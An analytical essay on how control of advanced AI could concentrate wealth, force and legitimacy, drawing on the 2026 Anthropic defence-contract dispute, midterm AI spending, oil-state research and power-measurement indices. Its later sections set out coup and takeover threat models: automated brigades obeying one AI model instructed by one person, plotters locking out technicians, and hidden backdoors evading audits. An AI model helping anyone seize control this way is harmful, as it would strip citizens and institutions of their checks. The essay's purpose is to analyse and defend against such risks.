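States control the territory where companies keep their buildings and staff. The US government spent about $3.3 billion on AI research outside defence in the 2025 fiscal year, roughly 3% of what private investors had put into American AI in 2024. Yet it could still shut Anthropic out of defence contracts, and only a court, itself part of the state, could limit the damage. This is strong evidence that having a leading model did not give a company coercive power in 2026.

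Small countries have a much weaker hold over AI companies. Segal warns that these companies could cut weaker states off from models or computing power in a dispute over tax or regulation. A government with no large data centres on its territory could still fine a company or ban its products, but a ban would also hurt any of its own hospitals and ministries that relied on those products. Even a large state's hold could weaken if its tax inspectors and police came to depend on one company's systems.

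Territory and law also make it easier for a government to combine these forms of power. A government that hosts all the leading developers doesn't need to build the best model, because it can make demands of whoever does. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that all the department's contracts for AI services must allow "any lawful use". Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the appeals court's hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao described AI as "a fundamental black box", which would fit any developer's model. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the ruling could let the government use this law against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with what it wants to do. Competition between five developers protects the public from any one of them, but does little to stop a government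 that can give them all orders.

The argument for convergence is therefore weak for a company overpowering a major state, at least while companies depend on suppliers and courts. It is considerably stronger for the leaders of a major state, who already have an army and a recognised right to give many orders, and could add AI labour to both. They would still have to overcome judges, voters and companies willing to refuse.

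### What would show convergence happening

One sign would be a large government giving way to an AI company because it could not replace the company's model. An increase in the time needed to switch suppliers would be an early warning. In March 2026 the department gave its units 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, and in November Michael said it was no longer using Claude for "war activities". He had an incentive to say the change had gone well, so an independent audit would be better evidence. If the next order like this allowed three years, or exempted the most important systems, the department would have become much more dependent on its supplier.

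If power converged on the state instead, developers would stop refusing the military's terms, either because a court had upheld an order compelling them to supply their models or because each had seen the consequences of refusing. The same few officials would then direct the models used by the army, the tax office and the public broadcaster. OpenAI's contract terms suggest this had not happened by November 2026, provided the department follows them.

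A common cause should also make several forms of power rise and fall together. It would support the argument if a developer took a clear technical lead and, within months, its profits, its influence over ministries and its role in military operations all grew. It would be stronger evidence if all three shrank when a competitor caught up. Anthropic's experience in 2026 is evidence against this, since it lost its case over defence contracts and less than two months later sold shares to the public as one of the world's most valuable companies.

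## How one form of power turns into another

Control of the best AI could increase several forms of power at once, but an actor can also use one form to gain another. There are six such conversions among wealth, coercive capacity and legitimacy. Most are difficult today because they depend on people who can refuse, leak the plan or resign.

### Money and force

Hiring soldiers is the most direct way to turn wealth into coercive capacity. In 2004 private backers paid for a plot led by Simon Mann, a former British officer, to overthrow the government of oil-rich Equatorial Guinea. Police in Zimbabwe arrested Mann and nearly 70 other men when their plane stopped in Harare to pick up weapons. The backers could afford the plane and the guns, but a plan that needs 70 men is hard to keep secret. With robots, a rich plotter would need far fewer recruits. He would still need someone to supply the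 robots, and governments license arms factories and control their exports. Those controls will matter more if plots need fewer people.

Turning coercive capacity into wealth has been much more common, because states can take property by force. *Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector* (Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin, 2011), which covers 1960 to 2006, found that governments were more likely to seize oil companies when oil prices were high and political institutions were weak. Courts and legislatures evidently protect owners, but governments are more tempted to seize companies that are worth more. Russia's treatment of Yukos fits this pattern.

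A government that seized a software company in 2010 might have ended up with an office building and some code that nobody left could maintain, because the engineers could resign. If AI systems did the engineering, the company would be more like an oil field, which can't leave the country. Most of its value would be in data centres, which are hard to move, and in trained models, which a government could copy. Its owners would have to rely more on the courts, and on the government's fear of scaring off other investors, to protect them from seizure.

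### Money and the right to decide

Rich people rarely buy a recognised right to rule, but they can influence those who have it. If a legislature passes a law that a lobbyist wrote, people obey it as they would any other law, so the lobbyist benefits from the legislature's legitimacy without having any of his own.

The best-known evidence that wealth turns into political influence in the United States is Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page's *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), which compared 1,779 proposed policy changes from 1981 to 2002 with surveys of what Americans wanted. Considered separately, the views of middle-income people and of affluent people, those at the 90th income percentile, both predicted which changes were adopted. When both groups and the main interest groups were included in one statistical model, the estimated influence of middle-income people fell to almost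 zero, while affluent people kept most of theirs. A change that one in five affluent people supported had an 18% chance of being adopted, and one that four in five supported had a 45% chance.

Critics replied that affluent and middle-income people mostly want the same things. *When Do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, 2017) found that majorities of both groups agreed on about 90% of the proposals. On the 185 where they disagreed, the affluent got their way 53% of the time and the middle 47%. Gilens and Page answered that people who get what they want only when richer people want it too have little influence of their own. That is a fair point, but when two groups' views are so similar, it is hard to tell statistically whose views mattered. The "affluent" in Gilens and Page's study had household incomes of roughly $146,000 in 2012 dollars, so the study is weak evidence about what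 a technology founder's fortune can buy.

There is better evidence that money buys access. In *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), Joshua Kalla and David Broockman describe an experiment in which an advocacy group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings. The group told some offices, chosen at random, that the attendees were campaign donors. Senior officials in those offices took part more than three times as often. Access does not necessarily change how a member of Congress votes, though.

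### AI money in the 2026 midterms

AI developers, executives and investors had given over $180 million to political groups before the November 2026 elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). Two rival networks of super PACs, which may spend unlimited amounts on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates, did most of the spending. One network, Leading the Future, wants light federal rules that override state laws. Its donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The other, Public First, wants stricter safeguards. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that Anthropic provided half of the $80 million raised by Public First Action, which is part of the Public First network. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) notes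 that Anthropic stipulated that its gifts could not pay for election campaigns. However, a group that receives money for other work can spend more of its remaining money on elections.

NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives these results, with two of Leading the Future's races still uncalled:

| Network | Spending | Candidates backed | Elected to Congress |
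|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | At least $54 million | 48 | 41 |
| Public First | More than $63 million (its own figure) | 17 | 10 |

Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that a tracker run by the writer Molly White counted only $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. The networks' own totals are probably higher partly because they include state races. Adding up each committee's accounts would also give too high a total, because money passed between committees would be counted twice. Libnanews' *Élections américaines : l’IA finance la bataille des règles* reports that Leading the Future's main committee had paid out $52 million by mid-October, of which $47 million went to other committees that then spent it.

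The win rates are weak evidence of influence, because a group can raise its rate by backing candidates who would have won anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows this for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which the AI groups copied. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourites but only 10 of 18 competitive ones, and about half its money backed losers. Leading the Future also spent mostly on safe seats in the general election. The most its network spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, who lost even though Trump had won the state by 18 points two years earlier.

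Leading the Future's most prominent success was in a Democratic congressional primary in New York, where it spent over $8 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law. Public First spent more, about $15 million, to support Bores, but he lost. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so defeating Bores did not give Leading the Future a nominee who opposed regulation.

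Many of the networks' advertisements avoided the subject of AI. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) describes one that praised a Texas candidate as a Trump conservative and mentioned only "promoting American technology investment". *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) found that the same network praised a Utah Democrat, Ben McAdams, for having "fought back against MAGA". McAdams won and now calls for federal guardrails on AI. In Florida, the network spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who became governor-elect and came out in favour of state AI regulation. Neither man depended on the network for his authority once elected.

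Other things also hurt the candidates these donors backed. The president's party usually loses seats in midterms, and voters were angry about prices and the war in Iran, as The Straits Times' *US midterms* notes. Elon Musk spent $205 million in Texas, and his candidate still lost the Senate race there. The results are strong evidence that large spending could not guarantee victory in 2026, but much weaker evidence that it had no effect.

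Money may be more useful for stopping a law than for passing one. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so 41 senators can block them. But Leading the Future also wants Congress to override state AI laws, and that would need 60 votes too.

California's vote on Proposition 40, a one-time 5% tax on residents worth over $1 billion, is a better example of money used to block a policy. Opponents outspent supporters ten to one, according to WFTV's *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback*. Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, gave $102 million to a committee he founded to oppose it. CalMatters' *California voters reject Prop. 40 billionaire tax* (2026) reports that the tax failed by 52.8% to 47.2%. Voters also narrowly approved Proposition 42, which bars the state from taxing people's financial assets unless a later ballot measure reverses it.

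The money was not the only reason, since the Democratic governor and the state's largest teachers' union also opposed Proposition 40. The same voters extended a higher tax on incomes above $371,000. Some billionaires had left before the vote, and CBS News cites a Stanford estimate that their departures had put about $540 billion, or 30% of the state's billionaire wealth, beyond the tax's reach. A rich person who can credibly threaten to move can influence tax policy without paying for advertising.

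An owner's employees can also discourage political spending. Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million to Leading the Future after the Bores race, when many OpenAI employees objected. If AI did their work, an owner would have less reason to listen to them.

Legitimacy produces wealth mainly through taxes, and audits and corruption laws are supposed to stop officials from keeping the revenue. Most people pay a tax without being forced if they accept it as lawful and reasonably fair. When they don't accept it, collection becomes expensive. In 1990 the British government extended the poll tax, a flat local charge on almost every adult, to England and Wales. Millions didn't pay, riots broke out, and the government replaced the tax in 1993. AI could make governments less dependent on consent, because automated inspectors could pursue everyone who didn't pay. And if most income went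 to a few AI companies, a government could raise what it needed from them without needing anyone else's consent.

### Force and the right to rule

A ruler can use coercive capacity to gain legitimacy by controlling what people hear. In *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (2015), Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues found that radio slowed the Nazis' electoral gains while governments hostile to them controlled it. The effect reversed within weeks of Hitler becoming chancellor in January 1933. But the propaganda backfired in places where antisemitism had historically been weak. Hitler had also taken office legally, so the broadcasts added to an authority that many people already accepted.

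Generals who seize power often need outsiders to accept them too. *Coups and Democracy* (Marinov and Goemans, 2014) found that most successful coups since 1991 led to competitive elections within five years, whereas few earlier ones did. It attributes the change largely to Western governments, which began making aid depend on elections after the Cold War. A junta with a productive automated economy could do without the aid. It could also use AI assistants to shape opinion less visibly than a state radio station does, although the persuasive effects researchers have measured so far mostly fade.

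Legitimacy turns into coercive capacity when armed people obey whoever they think has the right to command them. It can also defeat a coup, because officers can use it to predict which side other officers will probably take. On 23 February 1981, Spanish officers held parliament at gunpoint and sent tanks into the streets of Valencia. King Juan Carlos appeared on television in uniform that night to back the constitution, and the coup collapsed the next day. In December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. The 190 members who got into the chamber voted unanimously to end martial law, and the troops withdrew.

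If the army were automated, people's belief that an order was unlawful would no longer be enough to stop a coup. A king's televised appeal against the coup, for example, would have no effect on robot soldiers unless their developers had programmed them to respond to him.

### Citizens' leverage

Governments serve ordinary people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI did the work and the fighting, and its owners paid most of the taxes, governments would have less reason to keep everyone else healthy, educated or content.

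*Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006), by Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, gives a well-known account of how such leverage produced democracy. When the poor threaten to revolt, the rich can promise them a share of the country's wealth. But crowds eventually go home, and then the rich can break the promise. Giving people the vote makes the promise credible, because voters can go on demanding their share after the danger has passed. In a simplified version, the rich concede the vote if

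*D* < *R*

where *D* is what they expect democracy to cost them and *R* is what repression would cost them. If *D* is 20% of their wealth and *R* is 30%, because strikes would close the factories and soldiers might change sides, they concede. If automated factories and police cut *R* to 5%, they repress.

AI might also reduce *D*, since even a low tax would raise a lot of money in a much larger economy. But the rich would have to trust voters not to ask for more.

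British history offers some support for this theory. *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution* (Aidt and Franck, 2015) found that places near the rural riots of 1830 and 1831 were more likely to elect supporters of the Great Reform Act, which extended the vote. Soldiers' leverage seems to have mattered too. *Taxing the Rich* (Scheve and Stasavage, 2016) studied 20 countries and found that governments raised taxes on the rich most when they sent mass armies to war, because it seemed unfair for the poor to fight while the rich kept their money.

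In *Inequality and Democratization*, Ansell and Samuels (2014) disagree with Acemoglu and Robinson, arguing that rising business owners demanded representation to stop the state from taking their property. If Ansell and Samuels are right, democracy depends less on workers' leverage, and owners of AI companies might still want courts and parliaments that restrain the government. But those owners would have no obvious reason to insist that everyone else have a vote.

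*The Intelligence Curse* (Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, 2025) compares AI to oil, which can fund a government that does little for its people. Suppose a government spends $10,000 on a year of schooling and later collects an extra $15,000 in taxes from the pupil. It gains $5,000, even if it cares nothing about children. If AI lowers the value of the pupil's work so much that the extra tax is only $1,000, the government loses $9,000. It would then keep the school open only if voters insisted or if it cared about children's education for other reasons.

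Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes a similar loss of mutual dependence between owners and workers. He thinks elites would have an incentive to undo reforms such as public education, and none to support a universal basic income. He also expects AI companies to gain the kind of leverage that workers would lose, because they could do as much damage as a national strike by denying a country access to critical AI systems. His claim about the companies depends on their having few competitors, but his claim that workers would lose leverage doesn't. Carvalho presents all this as an unlikely catastrophe that deserves attention.

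Pensioners are a strong counterexample to the simplest version of the argument that governments neglect people they don't need as workers or soldiers. Pensioners don't work or fight, and in many rich countries they receive more from the government than they pay in taxes, yet governments spend a great deal on them because they vote. Votes can therefore protect people whose work nobody needs. But workers share pensioners' interests because they expect to retire one day, and they could shut down the economy by striking if a government cancelled elections. Nobody knows how well votes would protect people in a country where hardly anybody had that power.

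### Oil states and Norway

Oil lets researchers test part of the argument, because a government can finance itself from an oil field without much help from its citizens. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross studied 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic. He suggested that their governments used the money to keep taxes low, pay for public benefits and build up their security forces.

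*Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) followed countries over much longer periods than earlier studies and found that growing dependence on oil didn't generally make them less democratic. Andersen and Ross (2014) replied in *The Big Oil Change* that the harm began only in the 1970s, when governments took control of oil income that had mostly gone to foreign companies. If they are right, the harm depends on who receives the money. That is a reason to expect AI income to do more political harm if it goes to a government than if it is spread over many firms and households.

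Losing leverage doesn't always make people poor. Gulf monarchies give their citizens free health care, public jobs and very low taxes. In 2011, as uprisings spread through the Arab world, Saudi Arabia announced about $130 billion in new spending. The government didn't need its citizens' taxes, but it apparently still feared a revolt. Automated police could reduce that fear. Being useful gives people leverage only if they are hard to replace. In Qatar, about nine in ten residents are foreigners, who do most of the work but have almost no political influence because the government can deport and replace them.

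When Norway found large amounts of oil in 1969, it already had competitive parties, strong unions, independent courts and universal suffrage since 1913. It is still one of the world's most democratic countries. It puts most of its oil income into a fund worth about $2 trillion and aims to spend only around 3% of the fund a year. Kuwait also had a large oil fund and an elected parliament, but its emir suspended the parliament in 2024. The emir already had far more power than Norway's king, so strong institutions probably explain more of the difference between the two countries' outcomes than the oil funds do.

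Norway is an encouraging but limited comparison for countries that are already democratic when AI arrives. Oil replaced only part of the government's need for taxes, and most Norwegians still paid them. The country also still needed people to teach in its schools, work in its hospitals and serve in its army. Norway's institutions kept working, but its people kept most of their leverage, so its experience can't show whether those institutions would survive if people lost that leverage.

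### When advantages feed one another

The conversions matter more if they form a loop. Suppose an actor's lead in each form of power decays by 10% a year as rivals copy it, and each form adds a fraction *c* of itself to every other form each year:

lead next year = 0.9 × (this year's lead in that form) + *c* × (this year's leads in the other forms, added together)

If the leads in *n* forms are equal, each of them is multiplied every year by

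0.9 + (*n* − 1)*c*

With two forms of power, the lead grows if *c* is above 0.10. With three, each form gains from two others, so the lead grows if *c* is above 0.05. If *c* is 0.07, the lead shrinks by 3% a year with two forms but grows by 4% a year with three.

Now let *c* be 0.07 and suppose that a company starts with a lead of 100 in wealth and none in coercive capacity or legitimacy. Over the first ten years its lead in wealth falls to about 60, so someone who watched only its wealth would think its advantage was fading. But over the same period it gains a lead of about 44 in each of the other two. After that, all three leads grow.

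Blocking a few conversions can change the outcome:

| Three forms, *c* = 0.07 | Long-run change in the lead per year |
|---|---|
| All six conversions work | +4.0% |
| Wealth can't buy force | +1.3% |
| Wealth can't buy force and force can't take wealth | −0.1% |

The numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured *c* or the rate of decay. In the model, gaining one form of power never reduces another, but a bribe costs money, and soldiers who fire on a crowd may destroy their commander's legitimacy. The model also leaves out thresholds, such as the minimum amount of money a coup requires.

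The model's most serious omission is how others react to a company's growing lead. Competitors can form alliances, courts can intervene, and voters can turn against a company because it has become too powerful. These reactions reduce *c* as the lead grows. Something like this may have happened in 2026, when some candidates won by attacking the AI industry's money. The model is therefore a poor forecast, but it shows why a weak link between two forms of power can matter when a third is also connected to both.

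### Blocked exchanges

The political philosopher Michael Walzer made a similar argument without the mathematics in *Spheres of Justice* (1983). He thought different goods should go to people for different reasons, with medical care going to the sick and political office to those who win elections. He distinguished monopoly, in which a few people hold most of one good, from dominance, in which holding one good brings people all the others. He was more concerned about dominance. Some people can be much richer than others without ruling them, as long as money can't buy votes, verdicts or soldiers.

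Walzer called the rules that prevent such purchases "blocked exchanges". One of his examples is the American draft law of 1863, which allowed a man to avoid military service by paying $300. Many people thought money should not buy this exemption, and riots followed in New York. Another example is Pullman, Illinois, a town that the railway-carriage maker George Pullman owned and governed as he liked. Walzer accepted that Pullman could own a factory, but not that owning houses and streets gave him the right to rule the residents.

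He also saw a problem with attacking monopoly directly. To keep everyone's wealth equal, a state would need enough power to intervene constantly, and people would then compete to control the state. This is a serious warning for AI policy, since many proposals to limit companies would give officials more power over AI.

Blocked exchanges, or bans on what money can buy, work best when power has to be bought. A court can punish a company for bribing a general, but a company whose model already runs the general's drones would not have to pay him for military power. Some rules would therefore also have to cover who may control an AI system and what they may use it for.

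### What each remedy would block

| Remedy | Conversion it mainly limits | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Redistributing income | Wealth into force or influence, by shrinking fortunes | Control of companies and of armed machines |
| Antitrust | Market power into influence over governments | A government's power over all the smaller companies |
| Campaign finance limits | Wealth into influence over lawmakers | Threats to leave, and ownership of media and chatbots |
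| Divided military command | Political office into sole control of force | Commanders who agree with one another |
| AI that follows the law | Wealth or office into unlawful force | Unjust laws and captured courts |

Redistributing income reduces what rich people can buy, but does nothing about coercive capacity that officials already hold. Suppose a country taxes away most of its AI companies' profits and pays every adult $40,000 a year. Incomes could be more equal than in any country today, but if twenty officials command the automated police, they can still arrest whoever they like. The payments may even give them a new threat, because they can stop paying anyone who criticises them.

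A wealth tax may not reduce control of companies much either. KTVU's *Prop. 40, California's 'billionaire tax' fails at the ballot box* reports that before the vote Meta announced a new class of shares that would let Zuckerberg sell up to half of his financial stake and keep his voting control. If he paid a wealth tax by selling those shares, he would be poorer but just as able to decide what Meta's AI does. Spreading control requires giving people voting shares or seats on the boards that make the decisions.

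Carvalho considers competition policy critical, and it addresses his worry about companies that could cut off a country's AI. A hospital with five possible suppliers can ignore a threat from one. But five small companies would find it harder to refuse a government than one large company does. Anthropic had the money to fight the Department of War in two courts at once, and a much smaller developer might not. Antitrust policy should probably aim for companies that are too small to dictate to a government but can still afford to take it to court.

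**Campaign finance.** The US Supreme Court's 2010 decision in *Citizens United* prevents Congress from limiting what companies spend on elections independently of candidates. The Campaign Legal Center wants to overturn the legal framework behind the decision. In the meantime, it recommends stronger disclosure and a stricter test of whether spending is independent. Political parties can also act without changing the law. The Democratic Party plans to require candidates to denounce certain outside ads before they can join its 2028 presidential primary debates, though it can't stop anyone from running the ads.

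*Money and Politics* (Avis, Ferraz and colleagues, 2022) found that stricter spending limits on mayoral campaigns in Brazil attracted a larger and less wealthy pool of candidates and made incumbents less likely to be re-elected. This is evidence against the common objection that spending limits protect incumbents, who are already well known. Limits could still strengthen people who don't need to buy advertisements, such as the owner of a social network or a popular chatbot, because their rivals couldn't spend much to compete.

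Dividing command of military machines and building AI that follows the law both limit coercive capacity directly, so they protect people even where wealth is very unequal. If no officer or politician commands enough machines to take over a country, a billionaire who wanted a coup would have to bribe several commanders, and a president couldn't carry one out alone. Machines that refuse unlawful orders would help against both. However, they would also make control of the law more valuable. A leader who controlled the legislature and the courts could change the law, and the machines would then obey orders that human soldiers might have refused because they thought them wrong.

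Someone has to enforce all of these remedies, so it matters when countries adopt them. Acemoglu and Robinson argued that people used a temporary threat to win a lasting right, the vote. Workers and soldiers still have leverage, so they could use it to secure rules about who may control automated police or what an army's AI must refuse to do. People with money can also secure lasting rules. Proposition 42 will keep limiting California's taxes until voters repeal it, however much richer the state's billionaires become.

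## Whether each form can be measured separately

Rules that stop money from buying soldiers are hard to enforce if nobody can tell who is gaining what. Economists and political scientists already measure wealth, military strength and legitimacy, but they designed most of these measures for other purposes and without robot soldiers or AI advisers in mind.

In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske described two tests for any such measure. A measure has convergent validity if it agrees with other measures of the same thing, as two thermometers in one room should. It has discriminant validity if it doesn't agree too closely with measures of different things. A thermometer whose reading rose with humidity would fail this second test. Campbell and Fiske also wanted researchers to compare different methods, since two questions in one survey can agree merely because the same nervous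 person answered both.

Even if forms of power rise together, it may still be possible to measure them separately. Taller people usually weigh more, but a person can gain weight without growing taller. Likewise, if a general seizes the capital without winning anyone over, a good index of coercive capacity should rise, but a good index of legitimacy should not.

### Wealth

Three measures of how unevenly people hold wealth are common. A top share is the fraction that belongs to the richest 1%, or to any other group at the top. The Gini coefficient compares every holder with every other. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which competition authorities use, adds up the squares of all the shares:

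HHI = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index adds up the squares of each holder's percentage share, so a monopoly scores 100², or 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized holders that would produce the same score. US authorities treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia has 83% of the market for AI chips, which contributes 6,889 by itself.

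The Gini coefficient and the HHI can rank the same two industries in opposite ways:

| Industry | Gini | HHI | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two firms with 50% each | 0 | 5,000 | 2 |
| One firm with 50%, fifty with 1% each | 0.48 | 2,550 | 3.9 |

The industry with two firms is perfectly equal by the Gini coefficient but about twice as concentrated as the other by the HHI. The HHI is the better guide to power here, since two people could easily agree on every price. The Gini coefficient also depends on which people are counted. If two of a town's 100 people each own one of the firms and nobody else in town owns anything, the town's Gini coefficient is 0.98, while the HHI is still 5,000. Because inequality and concentration are different things, this difference between the measures isn't a failure of convergent validity.

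Top wealth shares, such as the share held by the richest 1%, can stay the same while wealth becomes more concentrated within the group. The richest 1% of American adults are more than 2.5 million people. If the three richest took half of what the next hundred had, the top 1%'s share would not change, because all of them would still be in the group.

All three measures depend on data about who owns what. The economist Gabriel Zucman estimated in *The Hidden Wealth of Nations* (2015) that households kept about 8% of the world's financial wealth in tax havens. Most of that wealth belongs to rich people, so estimates based on tax records probably understate their share.

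Even complete records of ownership would be a poor guide to control. Suppose a family owns 51% of a holding company, which owns 51% of another, which owns 51% of an AI developer. The family's stake is worth 0.51³, or about 13%, of the developer, yet the family can win a majority vote at all three companies. A founder can do something similar with shares that carry ten votes each. If he owns 13% of a company in such shares, and everyone else has one vote per share, his share of the votes is

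(10 × 13) ÷ (10 × 13 + 87) ≈ 60%

Researchers should therefore calculate the HHI separately for ownership and for votes. The founder's stake adds 169 points to the ownership index and about 3,600 to the voting index. Vote shares can also mislead. If three shareholders have 49%, 49% and 2% of the votes, any two can outvote the third, so the one with 2% has as much say as either of the others.

A company can have some control over another by supplying its chips, models or loans, even without owning shares in it. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract from over 13,000 public documents who supplies, funds, owns or works with whom. The resulting network has about 9,700 organisations. A regulator could search it for chokepoints, or for circles in which A invests in B, B in C and C in A. Such circles can inflate the value of all three.

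The map is incomplete, because companies don't announce all their deals. Cen and colleagues also started their search from 36 large model providers, so coverage is best around those companies, which would make them look central partly for that reason. A simple count of links would give a joint press release the same weight as a contract for a developer's entire supply of chips.

### Coercive capacity

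The usual measure of a country's strength is the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC). Correlates of War's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)* gives scores for every state from 1816 to 2022. The index has six indicators: military spending, military personnel, energy consumption, iron and steel production, urban population and total population. A country's score is its average share of the world total:

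CINC = (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + *p*₃ + *p*₄ + *p*₅ + *p*₆) ÷ 6

where each *p* is the country's share of one indicator.

The index has poor discriminant validity as a measure of force. A country with 12% of the world's people, city-dwellers, energy use and steel, but no soldiers or military spending, would score 8%. So would a country with 24% of the world's soldiers and military spending and almost none of the other four. Combining these components made more sense for the world wars, when countries had years to turn steel and people into tanks and soldiers, than it does for a coup that is over in a day, for which the index is much less suitable.

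A single error can also change a country's score substantially. A typing mistake in Correlates of War once credited Russia with 15.2 million soldiers in 2000 instead of about 1 million. Correcting it cut Russia's score from 0.11 to 0.05.

In *The power of nations*, Beckley (2018) objects that measures like this exaggerate the strength of poor, populous countries such as China and India, because they don't subtract what a country spends on policing, protecting and serving its people. He finds that subtracting these costs better predicts who won wars and disputes involving great powers over the past 200 years. As a rough proxy, he multiplies GDP by GDP per person. If two countries have the same GDP but one has four times as many people, the more populous one gets a quarter of the score. But this assumes that governments will keep paying these costs. A ruler who no longer needed workers or soldiers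 could stop, and would then have more to spend on force than Beckley's measure suggests.

Military spending is also a flawed measure of capability. Kitchen points out that cost overruns, veterans' pensions and corruption all raise it without adding capability, and that one year's budget leaves out weapons bought in earlier years. Adding more indicators doesn't necessarily help. *Measuring national power in the postindustrial age* (Tellis 2000) notes that some aggregate indicators classed the Soviet Union and Iraq as relatively significant powers. In 1991 the Soviet Union broke up, and a US-led coalition routed Iraq's army in about six weeks.

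The German research institute BICC (2021) divides its Global Militarisation Index into spending, personnel and heavy weapons, which makes it easier to see what has changed. But the index compares each with the society's resources, so a small country with a large army for its size can outrank a superpower. It therefore measures how militarised a country is rather than how much force its leaders could use.

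Troop counts will be a misleading measure of military strength once machines do the fighting. The CINC score averages six indicators, one of which is military personnel. If a country with 20% of the world total on all six replaced all its soldiers with robots, its score would fall to 16.7%, even if the robots fought better. Military spending per soldier, which Our World in Data calculates, would rise sharply as robots replaced soldiers, so it could serve as an early sign of the shift, but pay rises and cost overruns would also raise it.

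National totals also don't show who inside a country could use its weapons. Stead and Hobbs's idea of human redundancy suggests that a better measure is the number of people whose cooperation a leader needs. Suppose a country has ten brigades of 2,000 soldiers, and any three could seize the capital. A plotter who needs every soldier in three brigades has to recruit 6,000 people. If 12 officers and technicians run each brigade and robots do the rest, he has to recruit 36. An index of personnel would show the army shrinking by 99%, although a small group could now misuse it much more easily.

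The minimum number of people who could stop the plotter also matters. They would have to disable eight of the ten brigades to leave him with fewer than three. That takes 4,000 people if 500 soldiers must refuse orders to paralyse a human brigade, but only eight if any one technician can shut down a robot brigade. In this example, automation makes a coup easier both to attempt and to stop, and the danger is greatest if the plotter can lock the technicians out. If all ten brigades obey one AI model and one person can instruct it, that person needs nobody else to carry out a coup.

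Auditors could estimate both numbers from records of who can issue, approve and cancel orders, then test the estimates in exercises. Kitchen similarly recommends war games and other simulations because they show how people respond to an opponent's advantage, which a list of equipment can't do. The numbers would depend on the task, since bombing a city takes fewer people than governing it. A hidden backdoor could also make the true number lower than an audit would find. Governments may be reluctant to publish a figure that helps plotters work out whom to recruit.

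### Goal-achieving capacity

There seems to be no standard measure of an organisation's general ability to get things done. Shares of computing power are easy to count, but they measure a resource rather than an ability. AI benchmarks test a model, but what an organisation can do with that model also depends on its staff, equipment and permissions. Kitchen finds research spending similarly hard to link to any particular capability.

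A more direct test would give several organisations the same varied projects, such as translating a large program, testing a drug and repairing a bridge, and record how long each organisation took and how much it spent. Researchers should also report what each organisation achieved with the same budget. Otherwise they would partly be measuring wealth again and would miss cases like SpaceX, which outperformed a much richer rival. Such trials would be expensive, so researchers would usually have to rely on records of completed projects. Those records are biased because organisations choose projects they expect to be good at.

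### Legitimacy

Gilley (2006), in *The meaning and measure of state legitimacy*, scored 72 countries, with 83% of the world's people, on a scale from 0 to 10. His data came from around 2000. He followed Beetham in dividing legitimacy into three parts:

| Part | Weight | Indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Views of legality | 25% | Survey questions about human rights, the police and the civil service |
| Views of justification | 50% | Three sets of survey answers about the political system, and the share of protests that involved violence |
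| Acts of consent | 25% | Election turnout, and taxes on income, profits and property as a share of central government revenue |

Denmark came first with 7.6 and Russia last with 2.3. The United States scored 6.8 and China 6.6, well ahead of France with 5.2.

The survey answers alone give a very different order, with Egypt (8.6), China (8.5) and Jordan (8.4) all above Denmark (8.2). The mass protests that forced Hosni Mubarak out in 2011 suggest that many Egyptians had not answered candidly, though they may have sincerely rated his state highly and changed their minds over ten years.

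Gilley's survey measures agree with one another but hardly at all with most measures of what people did. Views of legality correlated at 0.72 with satisfaction with the political system (1 would be perfect agreement), but at only 0.30 with the tax indicator, 0.08 with turnout and −0.04 with political violence. Campbell and Fiske worried about this pattern, because fear or politeness could have affected all the survey answers in the same way.

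Gilley argues that low correlations among the three parts are not a problem, because they make up legitimacy as income and education make up social status, and so need not move together. That is defensible, but it means that agreement among the parts can't be cited as evidence that the index works. He also gave views of justification extra weight, partly because they had the closest correlation with political stability. The index is therefore bound to match stability fairly well, and counting that match as a success would be circular. GSDRC's *Monitoring and evaluating legitimacy* adds that he had to narrow his indicators because he couldn't get the data he wanted for a varied enough set of countries.

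His measures of consent could also be misleading in an economy dominated by AI. If a few AI companies paid most of a country's taxes on profits, the tax indicator would rise, and the index would register more consent from citizens who had paid nothing. Turnout is a poor sign of consent where the law requires people to vote.

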